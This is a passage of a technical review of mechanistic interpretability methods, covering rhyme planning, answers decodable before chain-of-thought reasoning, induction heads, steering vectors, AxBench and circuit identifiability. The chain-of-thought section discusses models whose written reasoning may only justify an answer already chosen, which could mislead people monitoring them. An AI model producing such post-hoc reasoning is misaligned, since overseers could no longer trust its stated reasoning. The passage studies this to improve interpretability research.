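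An injected feature might make the model write a word wherever it is injected, in which case its effect would not be evidence of when the model plans. The researchers therefore used a position control, which applies the same intervention at other tokens. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, and the probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The suppression half of this control is weak because the suppressed features were active only at the newline, so there was little to suppress elsewhere. The injection half is more informative because "green" was not part of the model's plan at any position, so injecting it could have had an effect anywhere.

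The position control supports the claim that the newline matters in this couplet. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often the model plans this way. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write without planning. Outside researchers also can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

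### The same rhyme in open models

The first attempts to repeat the finding used much smaller models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." As evidence of planning, they looked for a feature that promoted a later word. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the output. No feature in the couplet met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" had a causal effect only at the last step, so this model seems to have improvised a rhyme. The same tests did find planning in some of the code the model wrote, so they can detect it.

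In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin ran a position sweep on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and at first reported that Anthropic's result had replicated. In one example from Gemma, the natural rhyme was with "about", and Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at each token of the prompt. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the prompt's final token, where it jumped to 0.46. That token comes directly before the rhyming word, so the intervention had changed the next word, not a plan for a later one. Jacopin published a correction in July 2026, stating that the newline has no causal effect in these models. A sharp peak in a position sweep is evidence of planning only if it lies well before the planned word.

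Tests on larger models gave more positive results. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models from one rhyme to another, such as from "sick" to "pain", using a single token at the end of the first line. When they steered at the line's last word, nearly every model switched to the new rhyme about as often as it had rhymed correctly without steering.

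To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and asked it to fill the gap. For example, they cut "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model has no reason to rhyme. If it still tends to choose a word that fits the rhyme, the earlier words in the second line must make such a word more likely. All the models chose a rhyming word more often than chance. Lines written under steering also made the new rhyme more likely, even though the first line had stayed the same. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested plan implicitly.

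Their result is less surprising than the one from Claude, because intervening at the last word changes the record of the word the model has to rhyme with. The model can attend to that record at every later token, so it may choose suitable words along the way without having picked a particular rhyme in advance. The newline is a more revealing place to intervene because it has no sound to rhyme with, so a rhyme found there must have come from earlier in the text. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

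Ma and Rui (2026) separated the two positions most clearly in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, probes at the newline did far better than such guessing. In the largest model of each family, the newline probes also clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line.

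They then used activation patching between pairs of lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line took on the other line's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

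Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models that relied on the newline. In the others, information about the rhyme was readable at the newline, but the models took it from the last word instead. From the probe results alone, a reader would have concluded that the largest models in all three families plan at the newline.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also tracked the information as it moved from the last word to the newline. When they patched one layer at a time, the last word stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, just as the newline began to affect it. They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching the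 comma, which in Gemma is a separate token between the last word and the newline.

These percentages come from five pairs of lines, and the interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiment tests forward planning but not backward planning. There is better evidence from Gemma 2 9B, which they did not test, that a plan at the newline shapes the words in between. In four couplets from that model, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from the last word and the newline. These heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on words in the middle of the line.

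Researchers don't know why one model does this and others don't. Size alone can't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom use it to shape the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour was real, but it did not generalise well to other language models.

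### Choices decoded before the reasoning

If a model chooses its answer before it writes its chain of thought, the reasoning may only justify that choice and could mislead people who read it to monitor the model.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small chat models on yes-or-no questions. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they trained a probe on the activations at the final colon, before the model had written any reasoning. The probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 on two of the four tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

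Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models choose between calling an external tool, such as a search function, and replying without one. A probe predicted the choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both main models on both sets of questions. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end.

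Both groups then steered the models along the direction that separated the two choices. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. At the highest strength, with reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues also flipped many answers and saw similar rationalisations, including a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Both groups found that unrelated directions had much less effect or none.

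These experiments show that the directions affect the choice, but they don't show when the model makes it. Cox and colleagues added their direction at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues added theirs both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Steering at every token could flip the choice equally often in a model that chooses before reasoning and in one that chooses at the last moment, so we can't tell the two apart from how often the choice flips. The rationalisations don't show when the model chose either, because the steering also acted on the reasoning and may have produced a bad argument that then led to the bad choice.

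Cox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest ending the intervention before the model states its answer. That would show whether steering the reasoning is enough to change the answer. An experiment would match the claim more closely if it intervened only on the last token of the prompt and then let the model reason without further intervention, similar to the single-token experiments on rhymes.

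There is also evidence that the early answer isn't final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with arguments for the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on the anachronism task, one of the tasks on which the probes were nearly perfect. Their term for the early answer, "pre-committed", is therefore too strong if it means that the model will stick to it. It is more accurate to say that the model leans toward an answer and usually keeps it because the reasoning it writes for itself usually agrees.

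The probe may be detecting information that makes one answer likely, rather than a choice the model has already made. For example, a model could represent that a sentence contains something impossible for its period. That would make "yes, this is an anachronism" the likely answer before the model has started choosing one. Cox and colleagues favour a version of this interpretation. The words most closely linked to their probe directions tended to be general concepts such as "impossible", rather than answer labels.

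### The word about to be written

Another problem is that a probe that seems to read the final answer in the middle of the reasoning could be reading the next word instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a chain of thought often names several candidate answers. Just before a model writes one of those names, its activations must contain the information it needs to write it.

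Normally the two are hard to tell apart, because the probe does best where the final answer is about to appear. On a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B identified the final answer 18% of the time (about chance) at 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion. One token before, it was right 86% of the time.

Han and colleagues distinguished the next candidate from the final answer by looking at moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer, using the same activations. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the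 final answer.

They ran several controls on this result:

- **Chance levels.** The next candidate was always a wrong one, so a probe could improve its guesses just by learning to exclude the right answer. The researchers gave that probe a higher chance level to beat.
- **Shuffled labels.** With the labels for the next candidate scrambled, accuracy fell to chance or below.
- **Other positions.** At random points in the same text where no candidate was about to appear, the probe for the next candidate was also near chance.
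- **Other layers.** The final layer has to predict the next token, so it might favour the next word unfairly. From layer 20 of 32 onwards, however, the pattern was the same.
- **A planted answer.** The researchers added a signal for the correct answer to the activations. The final-answer probe was right 97.5% of the time at full strength and 31.7% at one tenth of it, so it would have noticed a fairly weak signal of this kind.
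- **Larger probes.** On activations from before the reasoning, probes with up to 6.3 million parameters memorised more of their training data but did no better on new puzzles.

The planted answer is a positive control, so it narrows the possible explanations for the low score. The low score still doesn't rule out that the model represented an answer, because its answer might take a different form from the planted one.

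Han and colleagues also report the opposite result. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, probes could read the final answer much more easily than the next option to be mentioned, even before the model had referred to any of the options. When the model got a question wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting which option was true. The two experiments differed in the model, the task, the type of probe and the positions tested, and nobody knows which difference reversed the result. An attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

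The paper's own interventions were mostly inconclusive. Steering at the point where the model gives its answer changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers drew no conclusion. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, which is roughly what one would expect, since the activation just before a word has to carry information about that word. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention, which suggests that the next word and the final answer can be quite separate.

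The risk that a probe is only detecting the next word is much less serious in studies that probe before any reasoning, because the token after "Let's think step by step:" is not the answer, and a reasoning model doesn't begin its reasoning with a tool call. The risk matters more for claims that a model "knew" the answer a quarter or half of the way through its reasoning. A second probe for the next candidate answer is an easy way to check those claims.

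Some researchers try to find when a model reaches its answer without using probes, by inserting errors into a finished chain of thought and checking which ones reduce accuracy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a related flaw in this method. In tests of Qwen 2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, errors in the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted the line that stated the answer, the same kind of error lowered it by only 4 points. The last third seemed important mainly because it contained the answer. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, several models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the correct answer, although a 32-billion-parameter model was rarely misled.

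Garcia's experiments test how a model reads completed reasoning, which may differ from how it produces its own. For the second question, Garcia used probes during generation and found that the answer was settled early in fewer than 5% of cases. This doesn't contradict the results on anachronisms, because a model can often judge a single sentence at once, while intermediate steps are more useful for a problem with several steps of arithmetic.

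### Induction heads and in-context learning

Claims about training need a different kind of evidence. The standard example is induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text.

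They measured this ability by comparing a model's loss, or prediction error, at two points in a passage:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. In models with at least two layers, the score improved abruptly early in training, in the same short period that induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no abrupt improvement.

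The coincidence is striking, but many things change early in training, and both events could result from a third, such as the model becoming able to combine attention heads from different layers. Finding the same coincidence in dozens of models doesn't rule this out, because the third event would happen in each of them too. Researchers compare copies of a model saved during training, so if both events happen between two consecutive copies, they can't tell which came first.

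Removing induction heads from a finished model is a better test of whether the model uses them. Olsson and colleagues did this in small models and found that in-context learning got worse. But this ablation doesn't show that the ability first appeared because the heads formed, since the model might have acquired it in another way and come to rely on the heads later. To test that claim, researchers have to change the training run.

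### Changing the training run

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head decides how much weight to give a position by looking at a vector called its key. An ordinary induction head relies on an earlier layer for information about the previous token. The researchers supplied that information directly by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

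Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads cause the jump, the jump should now appear in one-layer models and happen earlier in two-layer models. Both predictions were correct.

This is much stronger evidence than the original coincidence, because the researchers changed when one event happened and the timing of the other changed too. It isn't conclusive, since the new keys would also help any other mechanism that needs information about the previous token. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence, and they described it that way.

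A second approach is to hold chosen activations fixed throughout training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers on an artificial task in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* For example, researchers can fix a first-layer head so that it attends perfectly to the previous token from the start. If the jump in ability then comes earlier, learning that step had been delaying it, and if the timing doesn't change, something else caused the delay. By fixing different parts, Singh and colleagues identified three smaller subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden change, so an abrupt jump in ability need not mean that any single component appeared abruptly.

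Researchers can also alter the data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning depends on features of the training data, such as whether items occur in clusters and whether many are rare. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes this approach more precise. It uses influence functions, which estimate each training example's contribution to an outcome, to find the examples that most affected the formation of induction heads. Many were repetitive, structured texts such as LaTeX and XML. Removing or repeating a small share of these examples changed how the heads emerged, whereas doing the same to random examples did not. In-context learning changed along with the heads.

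The random examples are a good control for the amount of data removed, but they don't rule out that the selected texts affect in-context learning by another route. Any method of reusing earlier text helps a model predict repetitive text, so removing such text could weaken in-context learning and induction heads separately. An experiment could test this by changing the data while holding the heads' behaviour fixed. If the data affects in-context learning through the heads, in-context learning should then stay the same.

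Other results from 2026 indicate that an induction function can persist while the heads that perform it change. Suppose head A contributes most to induction at one stage of training and head B contributes most later. A researcher who tracked only head A would report that induction had faded, even if the model continued repeated sequences as well as ever, and one who tracked only head B would date its appearance too late. Researchers who report when induction appears should therefore search all the heads again at each stage, and state whether they are dating the function or a particular head.

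## Claims based on steering

Steering changes an activation from $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The size of the change is $|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert$, so a long vector at low strength can change the activation as much as a short one at high strength.

Suppose a researcher steers a model along the difference between its average activations on formal and casual text, and its letters become more formal. The researcher could make any of these claims:

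- Adding the direction makes the model write more formally.
- The direction represents formality.
- The model uses this direction when it writes formally without any intervention.

The experiment directly tests only the claim about what adding the direction does. The direction might represent something that often accompanies formality, such as long words or business topics, or adding it might affect the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

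### Strengths, side effects and unseen prompts

A result at a single steering strength is weak evidence, because the effect often grows with strength and then collapses. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The target trait typically became more pronounced at low strengths, peaked and then faded, while the answers became less coherent and relevant throughout. A researcher who picks the best strength after seeing the results needs to confirm the effect on new prompts.

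*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reports a steering experiment with most of the controls one would want. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, along the probe's direction as it wrote new stories. They tried six strengths, pushed both forwards and backwards, and repeated the experiment with a random direction of equal size. At the second-highest strength, pushing forwards raised the share of relationship-changing events by 17 percentage points, and pushing backwards lowered it by 24. The random direction also lowered the share, so part of the backwards effect may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. The effects of both pushes still differed clearly from that of the random direction.

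Steering also changed the shares of other kinds of event, and at the highest strength 7 of the 100 stories steered forwards contained no events. The experiment is good evidence that the direction can control OLMo's stories, but much weaker evidence about how OLMo normally plans them, because the pushes that worked were at least 16 times the standard deviation of its ordinary activations along that direction. In Gemma-4-31B, a similar probe was about as accurate, but pushing either way reduced the share of relationship events, and many of the stories broke down.

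Research has found that a steering vector that works on average can do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, and that vectors often transfer poorly when the wording of the prompt changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) later studied 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may not describe any of them well. Because an average can hide prompts on which steering fails, a paper should report how often steering moves the answer the intended way, as well as the average change.

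Researchers should also check whether simply asking the model would work as well. Bas and Novak scored how strongly each trait showed in Llama's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

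Steering has a small lead on the first two rows, but across all behaviours its answers scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and 88. This comparison measures how useful steering is for controlling a model. It doesn't test what a direction represents, because a model could represent a trait along that direction and still respond better to a plain instruction.

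### Function vectors and equal-size controls

Comparing a steering vector with a random direction can make the vector look more specific than it is. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors, which researchers build to make a model perform a task such as translating into Spanish. To build each vector, they averaged the outputs of the model's most influential attention heads over 45 prompts, each with ten worked examples such as "dog → perro". They then added the vector to the model's activations on prompts that paired the same words with the wrong answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

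For a reference, they copied the final token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. They measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, and divided by the gain from the reference:

$$E = \frac{\text{average gain from the intervention}}{\text{average gain from the reference}}$$

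A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as the reference. Llama's task was to translate English into Spanish, and Qwen's was to change verbs from present to past tense.

| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three related directions, same size | 0.085 or less | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.085 or less | 0.175 |
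| Function vector at natural size | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | −0.015 | 0.014 |

In Llama, the function vector scored at least 0.739 more than any other direction, so its effect was specific among the directions tested. In Qwen, tests of the related directions showed that the effect was not specific. A researcher who had tried only the random direction would have missed this, because the function vector scored 0.544 and the random direction only 0.175.

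Two of the three related directions came from the same task, so it is not very surprising that they worked in Qwen. One was the difference between the correct and shuffled versions of the prompt being tested, and the other was the average of such differences over other prompts. The third was the function vector for a different task, and it also scored at least 0.612. This undermines the claim that Qwen's vector works because it carries the past-tense task in particular.

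The last two rows of the table show tests of whether steering recreates something the model does by itself. The function vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the typical size, the effect almost vanished. Inserting the correct prompt's own activation at the same layer also did almost nothing. Llama's vector is therefore specific, but it doesn't work by restoring the activation Llama would normally have there.

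These tests covered one task and intervened only at the final token, in one layer per model. The researchers had picked each layer because steering worked well there. These layers were fairly early, so the models may still have held information about the task at earlier tokens and moved it to the final token in later layers. The results therefore don't rule out that a similar direction matters elsewhere in the network.

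### An edit that the model computes with

Shih and colleagues also produced a case in which an edit does change a value that the model uses. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activations where the model had just written this bit, without changing the text, and checked whether the model worked out the next state from the edited value.

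In one version of the task it did so 80% of the time, and in another 91%, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. Changing the upcoming move changed the next state to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have produced this pattern.

They then steered the model on the first version of the task with a function vector, which produced the target state on 64% of new examples. The two methods look alike if judged by behaviour alone, but only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that carried the state. Later layers might have converted the rest into the usual form, and Shih and colleagues don't rule this out. Their stricter test was possible because they had trained the model to write out its state and knew the exact rule for updating it, whereas nobody has such a rule for formality or honesty.

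### AxBench and its rebuttal

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and had each method make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

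$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. To choose the strength fairly, the researchers tried 14 values on half of the instructions for each concept and scored the best one on the other half.

AxBench also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text, which it measured by AUC.

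| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting, fine-tuning and the difference between two average activations all steered better than the sparse autoencoders. A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept in their training examples. The detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

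The autoencoders may have scored low because their features are weak tools for control, or because the features' labels are wrong. AxBench took its concepts from automatically generated feature labels, which Wu and colleagues say tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature labelled "bridges" actually promotes place names, it will fail on bridges even if it steers well towards place names. The other methods didn't have this problem, because they learned from examples written to fit the label.

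Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would give better results. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for an autoencoder feature that was active on posts with the tag and inactive on others. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, the selected features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

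This is a real improvement, but the LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen took it from AxBench, where it applied to different concepts and layers. Prompting did better on the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. They also selected the most promising features, so the result shows that some features steer well but is little evidence of how well a typical one does.

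They also chose a separate strength for each feature, and say that AxBench used one for all of them. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept, so the choice of strength probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The score for including the concept is better evidence for their argument, because autoencoders were far behind prompting on it with the old labels and came close with the new ones.

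Both studies measure control. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and suggest that successful steering can confirm a feature's label as the "ground truth". Successful steering does show that the feature promotes the topic, but not that the model uses the feature whenever the topic comes up, or that no other direction would have had the same effect.

### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one direction. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

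$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the activation. Suppose some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the outputs, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ works too, so if there is one such direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ are interchangeable, although they point in very different directions.

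To test this, they computed steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added a random direction at right angles to each vector and used automatic classifiers to compare the outputs. They reported the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

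The algebra is correct, but it assumes a direction with no effect at all, and the experiments don't establish that the models have one. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how ordinary activations vary, rather than measuring $J$, and found that most of the variation lies in a small number of dimensions. A direction along which activations rarely vary can still affect the output strongly when someone steers along it, as the oversized function vectors do. The estimate also used only 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have shown no variation regardless of the model.

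In Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements, adding one of these directions changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering itself had. The steered texts therefore got similar marks for formality or politeness even though the model's predictions differed considerably. In one test on familiar prompts, $d$ also reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores, but a wider spread of scores would normally make $d$ smaller.

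Another comparison used two methods of finding the vector, the difference between averages and the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19. That fits the argument, but the difference would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much. In a clearer case, Braun found that seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

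Despite these objections, similar behaviour is still only weak evidence that two vectors represent the same thing, and success with one vector is only weak evidence that it is *the* direction for a trait. But this argument applies only to evidence from outputs. A researcher can often distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$ by checking which one ordinary activations vary along, and whether removing that variation changes the behaviour.

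### One vector, opposite preferences

A vector can also have the right effect on average because of something other than the concept it is named after. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many directions labelled "correct" or "safe" track how strongly the model already favours an answer. It defines this preference as the total probability of all the continuations that give the answer, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

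In one study, researchers built a vector by averaging the difference between activations on correct and wrong answers. They added this fixed vector to Gemma 3 4B on two sets of questions, one on social stereotypes and one on safety. The vector gave a larger boost to the answer the model already preferred, whether that answer was correct or wrong.

An average over all questions could easily hide the fact that a steering vector only strengthens the model's existing preferences. Suppose a vector only widens the gap between the model's preferred answer and the alternative by one unit of log-probability, and the model prefers the correct answer on 80 of 100 questions. The average margin in favour of the correct answer then rises by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and a paper might report a "correctness direction", even though the vector has corrected no mistakes and has made the model more confident in 20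 wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which one the model preferred. With Qwen2.5 7B, these probes picked the correct answer to 78% of a set of school science questions, compared with 50% for choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability. This supports the hypothesis, but the wrong answer a model prefers is often also the more plausible one, so the probes may have learned plausibility.

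The steering result comes from one small model and two datasets, and the researchers measured changes in the probability of listed answers, not the answers the model would write freely. Even so, it suggests an easy test for any claim to have found a direction for correctness, safety or honesty. Researchers can report the direction's effect separately for prompts where the unsteered model gives the wrong option a higher probability than the right one.

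### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have long used successful interventions as evidence of where a model stores information. If changing one part of a model changes its output about the Eiffel Tower, for example, they might infer that the fact is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right.

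The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Restoring the normal activations at a few neighbouring layers then recovers some of the probability that "Seattle" lost. The layers that recover the most supposedly hold the information. Separately, the researchers used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

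Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should work best at the layers that tracing picks out. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

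Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed a task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing helped predict success on that task, but ignoring it and always editing an early or middle layer still worked better. One possible explanation is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information from another.

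Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that steering has the same weakness. They repeated a well-known experiment that used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and steered them to make the model's answers more truthful. With the original method, the chosen heads clearly beat random sets of 16 ($p \approx 10^{-8}$), which looks like a successful negative control.

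The original method computes each head's steering vector from the same activations that the probes use, so heads that are hard to probe also get poor vectors. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads then did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but so did many of the random sets, which means the original comparison with random heads had mostly measured the quality of the vectors. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

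The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds. Each edit added its vector to only one head, but the strength of the edit could depend on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. A fixed strength, or one that depended only on the edited head, would be a fairer test of what a single head can do. Wang and Veitch also found that the heads chosen by probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so those heads may be connected with truthfulness in some way that can't be seen from how well steering them works.

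## Whether an explanation must be unique and stable

If editing random attention heads makes a model as truthful as editing the chosen ones, the edits can't show which heads matter for truthfulness. Other kinds of explanation have the same problem, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Two explanations count as rivals only if they explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A short summary of a circuit is therefore not a rival to a detailed description of it.

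Identifiability is easy to confuse with stability and replication. An explanation is stable if the same method produces it again on new data or with slightly different settings. Other researchers replicate it if they reach the same explanation in their own study.

A stable explanation need not be unique. ACDC, the method that removes connections one at a time, gives much the same circuit when rerun with the same settings. Within each layer, it normally tests the attention heads in order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled this order on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them. A second group using the original order would get much the same circuit as the first and miss the alternatives.

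Instability also doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a circuit may change between samples just because the samples are small, whereas an unidentifiable explanation would remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. They repeatedly resampled the examples for three tasks and searched for a circuit each time. For each pair of circuits from the same task and model, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8.

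A circuit can also be stable merely because many tasks need its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components recurred across examples of a task in five models. But removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the original task, so the circuits consisted largely of shared parts. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but changed from one example to the next.

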